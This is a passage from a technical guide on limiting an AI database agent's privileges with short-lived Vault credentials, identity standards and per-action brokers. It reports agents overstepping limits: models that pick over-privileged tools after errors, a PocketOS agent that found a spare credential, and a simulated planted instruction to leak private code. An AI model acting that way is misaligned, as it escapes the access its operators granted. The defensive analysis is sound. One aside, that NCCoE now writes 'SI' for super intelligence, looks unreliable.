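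Nobody has tested this design in practice. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has not built a full version and reports no measurements. From reading about the five incidents, Ganesan estimates that his or her own design would have blocked three and contained the other two. One component, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), is already a standard. It ties a token to a key that the sender holds, and NIST says it can mitigate many cases of token theft. A company can therefore ask whether its PAM product supports DPoP without waiting for the rest of the design.

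### Where the standards stand

In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), who work with NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposed a project on these questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and how to handle on-behalf-of requests. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources.

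The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk announcement. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, responded that every agent must have a unique identifier within the environment where it runs, and that the environment should supply the identifier as it does storage or computing power.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub (the centre now writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI). In September, NIST finalised the guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse that it had circulated as a draft (NIST, 2026). In October, it followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Galluzzo's talk on 10 November covered the planned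 demonstration project. But in mid-November, NCCoE still listed even a draft project description as a future step, so the practice guide probably won't be published soon.

Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the American government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

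The company with 40 databases has less reason to wait, because South concluded in 2025 that existing standards already work well for agents that use internal tools within a single organisation. South was more concerned that vendors would each build incompatible identity systems. Before buying an identity system, the company should check that it accepts SPIFFE documents and supports OAuth token exchange, so that the index agent can keep its identity if the company later changes its PAM product.

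## Issuing credentials that expire

People often leave credentials working long after they should have revoked them because they don't know what revoking them will break. GitGuardian, which searches code for leaked passwords and keys, found that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). The index agent's administrator password could easily last as long. Now that the agent has its own identity, the company can replace the password with access that ends after a few minutes, even if everyone forgets to revoke it.

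### Four ways to issue access

The company could let the agent check out a password the way the administrator did. The PAM product releases the stored password and changes it when the agent finishes or runs out of time. The account stays on the database throughout, with all its rights.

Some vaults change passwords on a schedule instead of requiring a checkout. In HashiCorp Vault, any authorized client can read the current password of such an account, so several sessions may share it. Lynch and Panchal warn in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* that this sharing can make it harder to tell who did what. Scheduled changes can also be delayed. According to HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine*, an administrator can set a window for the change, such as one hour each Saturday. If the change fails during that hour, Vault doesn't try again until the following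 Saturday.

A dynamic credential usually belongs to a new account, which the vault creates on the target system for one request and deletes afterwards. HashiCorp lists 15 types of database that Vault can manage, and 14 of them support this method.

Role activation temporarily adds a privileged role to an account that the agent already has. Between tasks the account has no privileged rights, but the agent remains eligible for the role. An agent can't pass the second identity check that administrators face, so a PAM service has to add the role and remove it when the period ends. A token that the agent obtained while the role was active may keep working for a while after the role is removed.

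Short-lived certificates need no change on the target system. The agent's program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one, along with its identity document, to a signing service. The service checks the request against its rules and signs a certificate that names the agent, the account or role it may use, and an expiry time. The target system checks the signature and the expiry time, and the agent proves that it holds the private key. After the certificate expires, the system rejects it, so nobody has to remove anything.

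Cloud session tokens work much the same way, with the cloud provider as the signer. They are harder to cancel than an account because there is nothing to delete. Amazon lets an administrator block every session of a role that began before a given time, but this also cuts off other programs using the role legitimately. Vault can instead create ordinary Amazon access keys, which it deletes as soon as someone cancels them, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*.

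| Method | What exists on the target system between tasks | Can the company cancel access early? | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password checkout | The account, with all its rights | Yes, by changing the password, but an open session may continue | Almost anything that accepts a password | The password change fails and old copies keep working |
| Dynamic credential | Only the vault's own account | Yes, by deleting the account, but an open session may continue | Databases and clouds that the vault supports | The deletion fails and leaves a working account behind |
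| Role activation | The agent's account, without the role | Usually, but tokens already issued may keep working | Cloud directories and other systems with temporary roles | A misled agent activates the role |
| Certificate or session token | Trust in the signer, and the account or role that the certificate names | Often only by blocking the whole account or role | Clouds, many servers and some databases | A thief takes the signing key and issues more |

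Minimum and maximum credential lifetimes differ between products, and often between settings of one product. A company should look up the limits for its own version, then test whether revoking access ends an open session.

The index agent works only on databases and performs six tasks a day, so dynamic credentials suit it well.

### One database credential from request to deletion

Before the first request, an administrator creates an account for Vault in each of the 40 databases, with the right to create and delete other accounts. She then tells Vault to change the passwords of its accounts so that no person knows them. She also writes a template for each database, which HashiCorp calls a role. It contains a default TTL, a maximum TTL and the database commands that create the agent's account. For the index agent, she sets the default to 15 minutes and the maximum to 30 minutes.

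HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* gives the order of events from there. Suppose that one database has slowed down at night, and at 02:00 the agent is ready to rebuild an index:

1. **Request.** The agent's program presents its identity document to Vault and receives a token that works only in Vault. With this token, it asks for a credential for that one database.
2. **Policy check.** Vault checks whether the token's policy allows the request. An ordinary Vault policy lists what a client may ask for, and doesn't cover whether the agent has an open task. The company therefore needs a service in front of Vault that compares the request with the task list.
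3. **Account creation.** Vault logs in to the database with its own account and runs the commands in the template, filling in a new user name and a random password. The user name is unique, so the database's log will point to this request and no other.
4. **Lease.** Vault returns the name and password with a lease, a record of how long they remain valid and whether the agent may extend them. This one runs until 02:15.
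5. **Renewal.** At 02:13 the rebuild is still running, and the program asks for another 15 minutes. Vault counts from the time of the request, so the lease now ends at 02:28. Vault can also grant less than the program asked for, so the program has to read the reply.
6. **Deletion.** The rebuild finishes at 02:18. The program cancels the lease and Vault deletes the account. If the program had crashed, Vault would have deleted the account at 02:28.

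Cancelling an agent's Vault token also cancels every lease the agent obtained with it, which is useful for stopping an agent that has several credentials.

A credential may not stop working as soon as its lease ends. HashiCorp's page on leases says that cancelling a lease makes the secret invalid immediately, but its page on databases says only that accounts become invalid "within a reasonable time" after a lease expires. Deletion can also fail. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, will not delete an account that owns a table, so an agent that created a scratch table could leave a working account behind. Even when deletion succeeds, a connection that is already open may survive.

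The administrator writes the creation commands and can also write the deletion commands, which should close the account's open connections and deal with anything it owns before deleting it. A daily job can compare the temporary accounts in each database with Vault's current leases and report any account that has no lease.

### Choosing the time to live

The company in the example should base its 15-minute TTL on measurements. For a month, it records how long the agent needs each credential, from issue to last use. At six tasks a day, this gives 180 tasks. If 95% of them end within 12 minutes, 15 minutes is a reasonable TTL, with a margin for a slow login or a busy disk. At most nine tasks a month will need a renewal.

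One week of records would be too few. It would contain 42 tasks, so the slowest 5% would be about two tasks, and one unusually large table could change the result. The company should also leave out runs in which the agent got stuck, so that they don't lengthen the TTL for every other task. It should measure again from time to time, because rebuilds take longer as tables grow.

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life, half of that life remains on average:

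15 minutes ÷ 2 = 7.5 minutes

The TTL also determines how much access lies open. HashiCorp's sample configuration has a default of one hour and a maximum of 24 hours, which makes a useful comparison:

| TTL | How long a stolen copy works, on average | Database-hours open per month, without renewals or early cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 45 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 180 |
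| 24 hours | 12 hours | Up to 4,320 |

The permanent password allowed 28,800 database-hours of access. If the program cancels each lease as soon as its task ends, the total falls to about 30 database-hours. A credential stolen during a ten-minute task then works for another five minutes on average.

Thieves don't necessarily steal credentials at random moments, though. Malicious software that waits on the agent's machine for a new credential could use it for nearly the full 15 minutes. Expiry is most useful against copies of a credential that someone finds later, in a log or an old conversation. It does very little against a planted instruction, because the agent follows it while its credential is valid.

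A short lifetime also doesn't limit what a credential allows while it is valid. In the worked example from Lynch and Panchal, a user asks an agent to list all products, and the log shows Vault issuing a credential from a role called "readwrite".

A TTL can be too short. In a demonstration by HashiCorp, employees ask a database questions in ordinary language, and each chat session gets a credential that expires after five minutes. That is long enough for a quick query, but the index agent's tasks take about ten minutes, so almost every one would need a renewal. Some rebuilds also leave a half-finished index behind if the agent loses access partway through, and somebody has to remove it. To avoid these problems, a programmer is likely to make renewal automatic.

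### How silent renewal brings standing privilege back

Many programs already renew their leases automatically. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* documents an older version of a library that connects Java programs to Vault. By default, the library renews each lease just before it ends, until the lease reaches its maximum length. Spring advises against turning this off because the program could lose its access.

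That is sensible for a web server, which needs its database all day. The index agent's program also runs all day, but it is waiting for a database to slow down. Suppose it has a credential for each of the 40 databases, renews them every 15 minutes and requests new ones when they reach the maximum. No credential has a TTL longer than 15 minutes, but the total is still 28,800 database-hours a month, the same as with the permanent password. NHI Mgmt Group's *How do zero standing privilege and ephemeral access differ in practice?* also notes that silent renewal can turn short-lived access into standing access.

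Renewing a credential extends the life of the existing password, so any stolen copy keeps working too. If the agent requests a new credential instead, the stolen copy expires on schedule.

Deckhouse's *Lease, renewal, and revoke*, the documentation for a similar vault called Stronghold, nevertheless recommends renewing credentials rather than requesting new ones, because a large number of leases slows the vault's startup and a mass expiry strains both the vault and the systems it manages. This load is a serious concern for an organisation with thousands of busy agents, but with six tasks a day, the company can issue a new credential for each task.

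Some tasks will still overrun, so the company has to allow renewals. The service that checks the task list should approve a renewal only while the task is open, and the 30-minute maximum should be firm. An agent that needs longer has to make a new request, and its owner can find out why a ten-minute job has taken half an hour.

One setting in Spring controls both the automatic renewal of leases and their cancellation at shutdown. If it is switched off, the agent's program has to cancel its own leases, and any it misses expire when their TTL runs out.

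None of this applies to secrets that a vault only stores. Vault gives those secrets no lease, although it sometimes returns a lease duration with them. If an agent uses a 15-minute login to read a permanent token, it can keep using that token after the login expires.

### Whether a vault removes standing privilege or only guards it

Most companies are far from zero standing privilege. In a study by CyberArk, a PAM vendor, 91% of organisations said that at least half of their privileged access was always on, and only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access. NHI Mgmt Group cites these figures in a summary of an argument by Teleport, which sells access without a vault.

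Teleport argues that a vault changes where a secret is kept and how often it is rotated, but the secret still exists. Anyone who checks it out can copy it and use it until the next rotation, so the account still has standing privileges. The vault also needs its own privileged accounts, which the organisation then has to protect.

According to NHI Mgmt Group's summary, Britive, another vendor, argues that even a credential that lasts minutes can leave standing privilege behind if it gives access to a permanent privileged account. In Britive's view, the permission itself should be created on the target system when the task starts and removed when it ends.

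Teleport and Britive each sell the alternative they recommend, and both underrate what a good vault does. A password that nobody can read between tasks is much safer than one in a configuration file. Teleport's argument is mainly about stored passwords, but HashiCorp Vault can also issue dynamic credentials, and it deletes the whole account afterwards, as Britive asks.

Britive's test is still the better one, because anyone can apply it by looking at the target system between tasks. A checked-out administrator account fails the test however often its password changes, and so does a 15-minute certificate for a permanent administrator account. The index agent's dynamic credential passes because the database has no account for the agent between tasks.

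But Vault has its own account on the database, and that account is always active. If it can create accounts and give them any rights, it can create an administrator. Across 40 databases, this comes to 28,800 database-hours of administrator-level access a month, so the company has moved its standing privilege from the agent to the vault. Britive's approach can't avoid this entirely, because whatever creates permissions on a target system needs the right to do so.

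Moving the credentials into Vault is still worthwhile because Vault runs ordinary code that follows fixed steps. It never reads a customer's address field to diagnose a slow query, as an agent might. The drawback is that one successful attack on Vault now gives the attacker access to every database.

The company can limit the damage from such an attack. In PostgreSQL 16 and later, an account that creates other accounts can grant them only the roles that an administrator has allowed it to grant. Vault's account could then create index maintainers but not administrators. Where a database has no such limit, the company should treat Vault's account as an administrator account. The company can accept logins to that account only from Vault's servers and raise an alarm whenever a new account appears without a matching lease.

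### Attacks on PAM systems

Attackers have repeatedly targeted the companies and products that guard privileged access. On 8 December 2024, BeyondTrust, a PAM vendor, told the US Treasury that an intruder had obtained a key used to secure its remote support service. In a letter to the Senate, the US Treasury (2024) wrote that the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, access some Treasury staff's workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

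The incident involved 17 BeyondTrust customers, according to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a Western Australian government advisory. The attackers used the key, which belonged to BeyondTrust's infrastructure, to reset the passwords of local accounts in the customers' systems. Rotating passwords frequently does not stop an attacker who can set new ones. With fewer permanent accounts, the attackers would have had less to reset, and an alarm on every unexpected reset might have exposed them sooner. A key tied to one machine would also have been harder to use elsewhere. The Treasury wrote that it had access to detailed logs to support its response.

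BeyondTrust's products had another two serious flaws in 2026. The first affected both the remote support product and Privileged Remote Access. A security researcher found it and reported it privately, according to Help Net Security, but attackers still exploited it. In the advisory *BeyondTrust OS Command Injection Vulnerability*, the Californian government's Cal-CSIC noted that customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves, and it expected more attacks on those who hadn't.

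In the second case, the attackers were using the flaw by 29 August, about a month before BeyondTrust began to look for it, and they found a way to get every credential stored on the affected appliance. Greig (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* that the attackers could also make file changes that survived a restart and a configuration reset. The security firm Mandiant advised treating any vulnerable appliance reachable from the internet as potentially compromised until somebody had reviewed it.

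Prompt updates could not have prevented the August attack, but keeping the appliance off the public internet would have made it much harder. Installing the update afterwards was not enough, because the stolen credentials still worked and the altered files might remain. An organisation in this position has to change every credential the system held. Dynamic credentials shorten that list, but those left on it are still dangerous if stolen. The company with 40 databases would mainly have to change the passwords to Vault's own 40 accounts, which are the most powerful ones it has.

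Other vaults have had flaws. Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025) reported that in 2025 researchers at the start-up Cyata found 14 flaws in HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk's Conjur, some of which could lead to a complete takeover. Nine were in Vault. Both companies fixed their products, and CyberArk told SecurityWeek that it knew of no attacks that used the flaws in its product.

A vault can also be open to misuse without any flaw in its code. NHI Mgmt Group lists a 2024 finding by the monitoring company Datadog about Microsoft's cloud vault, Azure Key Vault. People with the "Contributor" role could add themselves to a vault's access rules and then read every secret in it. Anyone who can change a vault's access rules can in effect read its contents, so the company should treat such people as administrators of all 40 databases. It should also never let an agent maintain the vault that supplies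 the agent's credentials.

In the most recent case, HashiCorp detected a possible intrusion into its own software build systems on 5 December 2026. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with published releases, but the company is still investigating whether an intruder reached the credentials it uses to sign them. It advises customers to review their logs and avoid automatic upgrades for now.

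This advice is awkward to combine with the lesson from BeyondTrust, where customers who updated slowly were at greater risk. The best compromise is probably for a person to check the vendor's latest notices before deciding on each update to the vault, and to decide within hours if attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

### When the PAM system is down

An agent that needs a new credential for each task can't start a task while the vault is unavailable. Lynch and Panchal list this dependency among the drawbacks of dynamic credentials. A company may be tempted to give the agent a spare password, but that would again be a standing privilege, and one that people rarely check.

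Index maintenance can wait, so the agent should simply stop:

1. If it can't get a credential, it tries again a few times at growing intervals, for perhaps ten minutes.
2. It then leaves the task in the queue, notifies its owner and ends the run.
3. If it already has a credential, it may finish the current rebuild but not start another.
4. When the vault is back, the agent makes a new request, and the usual checks apply. The database may have recovered in the meantime, or an administrator may have rebuilt the index herself.

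The company should build these steps into the program that runs the agent, because an instruction in the prompt is too weak. The agent at PocketOS had safety rules, but when its credential didn't work, it looked for another one.

During an outage, the vault also can't delete accounts it has already created, so a 15-minute credential could work for hours. For some databases, the administrator can prevent this by including the expiry time in the commands that create the account. PostgreSQL, for example, then rejects the password after that time, even if Vault is down. The daily comparison of accounts with leases should run as soon as the vault is back.

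People may need to get into a database while the PAM system is down, so companies keep an emergency account whose password is stored outside it, for instance in a safe. Every login to the account sets off an alarm, and the password is changed after every use. The agent should have no way to reach this account. If an agent does work that can't wait, such as blocking an intruder, the company should run a second vault server that takes over when the first one fails.

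## Limiting a credential to one task

An agent with a 15-minute credential can still destroy a database in the first few seconds. The company therefore has to limit both what the index agent can do and how long its access lasts.

### Resource, operation, argument and time

Suppose the orders database, one of the 40, has slowed down, and the agent has traced the problem to a single index. The company can limit the credential for the repair in four ways:

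| Limit | For this task | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The orders database | The vault, which creates an account in that database only |
| Operation | Read statistics and rebuild indexes | The database's own permissions |
| Argument | The one index at fault | Usually a broker or a stored procedure that checks each command |
| Time | 15 minutes | The vault and, in some databases, an expiry date on the account |

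Limiting the resource takes no extra work, because the vault already has a separate template for each database. Limiting the arguments is harder. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that cloud permission systems can usually restrict the operation and the resource, but not always a detail such as the port number in a firewall rule. When they can't, another program has to check those details in each request.

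Limiting a credential to one operation can also be difficult. Before version 17, PostgreSQL let only a table's owner or an administrator rebuild its indexes, and an owner can also drop the table. Version 17 added a separate right called MAINTAIN, which covers index rebuilds and a few related jobs, such as clearing out dead rows. It doesn't let the account drop the table or read its contents.

With an older version of PostgreSQL, an administrator can write a stored procedure, a small program inside the database, that runs with the owner's rights and only rebuilds indexes. The administrator then gives the agent only the right to call that procedure. The procedure can also check the index name that the agent passes as an argument. But PostgreSQL can't run its non-blocking kind of rebuild inside a procedure, so nobody can change the table's data until the rebuild finishes.

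With these limits, the agent still has about 30 database-hours of access a month. But its permissions now let it change data, not administer the database, so it can't drop a table.

### Combining the limits of person, agent and session

When an agent acts for a person, Vault permits only what three sets of permissions have in common, according to HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?*:

effective permission = person's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling policy ∩ permissions in this session's token

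The agent can do only what the requester's permissions, the ceiling policy and the session's token all allow, which is the overlap (∩) of the three sets. Suppose an administrator who may do anything in all 40 databases asks the agent to repair the index in the orders database. The ceiling policy lets the agent read statistics and rebuild indexes in all 40, but the session's token permits only a rebuild in the orders database, so that is all the agent can do. If a trainee who may only read statistics made the same request, the overlap would be empty and the agent could do nothing.

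Different parties usually set these limits at different times. The company gives the administrator her permissions when she takes the job, the agent's owner agrees to the ceiling policy at registration, and a program requests the token's permissions for each session. One careless setting therefore doesn't give the agent access to everything, but it can go unnoticed for a long time because the other two limits hide it.

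When an agent acts for a person, its own permissions don't affect what it can do. In the preview that HashiCorp announced, the overlap also included the agent's ordinary policies, so a company that set up its agents from the preview should check that any limits it relies on are in the ceiling policy.

For an agent that acts under its own authority, the rule is different:

effective permission = agent's own permissions ∩ permissions in this session's token

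The ceiling policy drops out, so for night-time maintenance the company should make the agent's own policy at least as narrow as the ceiling.

### Writing a task into a token

An ordinary OAuth token describes access with short labels. GitHub's label "repo", for example, covers every repository the user can open. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension to OAuth, replaces such labels with structured entries in a field called `authorization_details`. For the index agent, an entry could look like this:

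```
{
  "type": "vault:path_access",
  "path": "database/creds/index-maintainer-orders",
  "capabilities": ["read"]
}
```

The path leads to the vault's template for index maintenance in the orders database. The word "read" is misleading because reading this path in Vault creates a new database account with whatever permissions the template grants. If the template gave administrator rights, a "read" token would make the agent an administrator. The entry limits which credential the agent can get, and the database's permissions limit what the agent can do with it.

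Entries can also restrict the arguments of a request to Vault. HashiCorp's *RAR enforcement* explains how these restrictions combine with Vault's ordinary policies. An argument must be on the allowed lists of both the entry and the policy, and neither may prohibit it. The request must also include every argument that either one requires.

A request needs to match only one of a token's entries, so every entry a program adds "just in case" widens what the token allows. HashiCorp's documentation is inconsistent about wildcards. One example has a path ending in an asterisk, but its *RAR type specification* describes exact path matching. It is safer to write out each path in full and test it.

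By default, Vault rejects an agent's token if it lacks the `authorization_details` field. An operator can make the field optional, but HashiCorp's *Make RAR optional* recommends this only during a migration or for login services that don't support RAR. If the field is optional and an agent acting for a person presents a token without it, only the person's permissions and the ceiling policy limit the agent, as HashiCorp explained when it released these features in Vault Enterprise 2.1.

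### HashiCorp's code-review agent

HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* applies the rule to an invented team. Danielle, a developer, wants an agent to do the first review of pull requests (proposed code changes). The agent needs a GitHub token from Vault to fetch the code and post comments. Danielle can read and change the team's repository tokens and its production secrets. The team wants the agent to read only the repository tokens and change nothing in Vault.

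1. **Registration.** Oliver, who runs Vault, creates separate identities for Danielle and the agent. He registers the agent with a ceiling policy that permits reading repository tokens, and gives it no policies of its own. Vault adds two default policies to the ceiling unless he turns this off, so he should read those as well.
2. **Two logins.** Danielle logs in to Auth0, the team's login service, through her browser and receives a token. The agent's token comes from the same service, in return for a client ID and a secret.
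3. **Token exchange.** An application sends both tokens to Auth0, along with the `authorization_details` for the session. Auth0 checks the two tokens and returns a delegated token, which contains Danielle's identity, the agent's identity and the requested permissions.
4. **Request.** The agent presents the delegated token to Vault with every request. Vault checks who issued the token and for which service, looks up both identities and works out the overlap.

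The tutorial then runs four tests:

| Request | Danielle's permissions | Agent's ceiling policy | Session's token | Result | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository token | Permit | Permits | Permits | Allowed | All three agree |
| Change the repository token | Permit | Forbids | Permits | Denied | Ceiling policy |
| Read the production database password | Permit | Forbids | Permits | Denied | Ceiling policy |
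| Read the repository token, with a session token for the production password | Permit | Permits | Forbids | Denied | Session's token |

The two tests of the ceiling policy are well designed. In both, the session's token and Danielle's permissions allowed the exact action the agent tried to take, so only the ceiling policy could have caused the refusal.

The last test is less realistic because its session token is for a secret that the ceiling policy forbids anyway. In everyday use, the session token has to stop an agent that may read one repository token from reading the others. None of the tests checks that a request is refused because the person using the agent lacks permission, although a main reason for the rule is to stop people from using agents to exceed their own rights. A company should add tests for both cases, using a colleague with no access to repository tokens for the second.

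### Three problems with the tutorial

All four tests gave the right result, but the tutorial's setup weakens the protection in other ways.

**The sample delegated token lasts a day.** Its issue and expiry times are 86,400 seconds apart. HashiCorp promises that token lifetimes will fall "from days or weeks to minutes", but this may refer to the token that Vault creates internally, which HashiCorp says exists only for a single request. The agent, or a thief, can present the delegated token repeatedly until it expires. A stolen copy would work for another 12 hours on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the index agent's database credential.

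Vault's settings for tokens from a login service, listed in HashiCorp's */sys/config/oauth-resource-server*, don't include a maximum age, so the team has to shorten the tokens' lifetime in Auth0. It should do the same for the two login tokens, which also last a day.

**The GitHub token can remain valid after the session ends.** Vault only stores this token, so the agent's copy works until it expires at GitHub or someone revokes it there.

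The read-only access that HashiCorp describes applies only to the secret in Vault. On GitHub, the same secret must allow some writing because the agent posts comments. The secret may also work in repositories unrelated to the review.

GitHub offers a better kind of token for limiting access to one task. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an organisation can register a program as a GitHub App, which can then obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories with named permissions. To end access sooner, the team would have to cancel the token early or put a broker in front of GitHub.

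**The agent inherits the means to get more tokens.** The tutorial's launch script exchanges the tokens and then starts the agent in the same environment, so the agent inherits Danielle's login token, its own login token and the application's client secret, which is everything the script used for the exchange. The code the tutorial installs in Auth0 copies the requested permissions into the delegated token without checking them against a list. A misled agent could therefore repeat the exchange and get access to any other repository token that Danielle can read. The ceiling policy would still protect the production secrets.

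The same code also accepts an exchange without the agent's token. The resulting token would identify only Danielle, so the ceiling policy would not apply to it. Vault should still refuse it, because Vault rejects these tokens from any identity that isn't in its agent registry, and the tutorial doesn't register Danielle. But the registry would then be the only check stopping a misled agent from reaching the production secrets, and the tutorial doesn't test it.

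Following the whole tutorial in one terminal window also leaves the agent's client secret and a management token for Auth0, the login service, in the environment. Anyone who has the management token can change Auth0's settings.

To correct this, the team should run the exchange in a separate program and start the agent with a clean environment. The Auth0 code should reject any exchange that lacks the agent's token or requests a permission outside a fixed list for that agent. In HashiCorp's other design, from Lynch and Panchal, a separate tool server logs in to Vault and fetches the credentials, so the agent doesn't need them.

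### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

An agent may use more power than a task requires, even within its limits. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three with modest rights and three with greater ones. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might read only the calendar or search the whole workspace, including emails. The modest tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

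Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. On the database tasks alone, the rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude to 67.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, but in 13 it chose one after trying one modest tool, and in 35 after trying two. The index agent will often run into such errors, because a rebuild can fail when another program has locked the table.

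Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. After models were trained to refuse harmful requests, one model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

In these simulations a modest tool was always enough, which isn't true of real work, and newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often the index agent would overreach. The large differences between models are more useful. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model may get one that behaves much worse after an error, so it should repeat this kind of test with its own tools before every model change.

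### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues use that study to argue that an agent should know what its access costs. They propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent has a small baseline of rights and can request more within an "envelope" set by its owner. The extra rights draw on a budget that slowly refills. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws all the extra rights.

The cost depends on how much extra access the agent holds and how risky the session has become:

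cost per minute = stiffness × the sum of (power × hardening) over every extra right

- **Power** is the level of access, weighted 1, 3 or 9 as in authority-time.
- **Stiffness** rises as the session approaches a dangerous combination of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send it out. It is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two. The system refuses the third, whatever the budget.
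- **Hardening** starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests.

Untrusted text and sensitive data continue to count after the agent has given up the access, because the model has already read them.

The authors illustrate this with a coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilling at five a minute. The agent has to repair a public project, and its session already includes untrusted text. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it also requests the right to write, which raises the cost to about 14 units, and six minutes later it gives up both rights. The total is 93 units:

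6 minutes × 1.5 + 6 minutes × 14 = 93

Requesting both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

In a second example, the agent receives a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget is too small to add a ninth repository, and about ten minutes later it runs out and the agent loses access to the first eight. The system also refuses both of the agent's attempts to publish, the second after it has lost access to the private repositories.

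The rule about combinations stopped the leak in this example. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could read, and eight repositories is already a lot. The example is also a simulation with parameters chosen to make the system's behaviour visible, so it doesn't show how a real agent would respond to prices. The system can count only access that it issued itself, so if the agent found a spare token in a file, as an agent at PocketOS did, the budget would not register it.

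The same rule would stop the index agent from rebuilding an index after sampling customer rows to diagnose a slow query, because the rows contain sensitive and untrusted text and a rebuild changes the database. The company could let the agent read statistics instead of rows, but it would have to filter out any sample column values the statistics include. Or it could split the work, so that one session diagnoses the problem and passes on only the name of an index, and another session rebuilds that index after ordinary code checks the name. Splitting the work takes more effort, but it would also stop most instructions planted in an address field from reaching the session that can change the database.

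### Whether labels change an agent's choices

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested one part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They gave eight models the same 544 tasks, in 27,456 total runs, and added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool. The agents could ignore the label.

On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels that gave irrelevant information (the tool's typical response time) didn't reduce that share significantly on any model. But most of the improvement was only a delay. The agents tried each modest tool once, got an error each time and then used a powerful one, although retrying a modest tool would have worked.

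The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the fewest permissions and retry first. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3% of the tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of the tasks without labels or the instruction. It usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but it is what the company wants for index maintenance, because that work can wait until morning.

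Labels take almost no effort to add, so the company may as well use them, provided they come from a source an attacker can't edit. The company still needs limits the agent can't ignore. Nobody has yet tested the budget.

### One credential for one signed action

Surapani and colleagues argue that organisations should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent for a whole session. He and Yu built a system that does this for changes to cloud infrastructure. Their Sovereign Execution Broker carries out an action only if it has a signed certificate for exactly that action. For the index agent, it could work like this:

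1. The agent proposes to rebuild a particular index in the orders database.
2. A separate approval system checks the proposal against the company's rules. If it passes, the system signs a certificate with the operation, the target, the arguments, an expiry time and the state of the database at that moment.
3. The agent's program sends the request and the certificate to the broker. The broker checks that they match, and that the certificate is genuine, current and unused.
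4. The broker looks at the database again. If something relevant has changed since the approval, it refuses.
5. The broker obtains a short-lived credential for this one action, carries out the rebuild itself and signs a record of the result.

If the target system can't enforce one of the limits, the broker has to check it on the way through, or refuse the request.

He and Yu tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. It added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to a change in an Amazon firewall. Neither delay would matter in a ten-minute rebuild. They also simulated 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of attack and fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker rejected every case. When an operator cancelled all outstanding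 certificates, the broker stopped accepting them within 5.2 seconds.

These results show that the prototype applies its own rules correctly and quickly, but less about how well it would resist a determined attacker, because He and Yu wrote the test cases for checks they had already built. The guarantee also depends on the target system rejecting changes from everyone except the broker and a separate emergency account. If the index agent's old administrator password still worked, the agent could bypass the broker.

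Even in this design, the credential can outlast the action. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, the same lifetime as the index agent's credential, even though the certificate covers a single change. He and Yu report 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, but its standard token service has a ten-minute minimum, so a company should check the 60-second figure before relying on it.

The check for changes also has to be set carefully. At its strictest, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload because something had changed in the background, and even an edited description could cause a refusal. A busy database changes every second, so the company would have to select the facts that matter, such as whether the index still exists and whether someone else is already rebuilding it.

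### Harm within the limits

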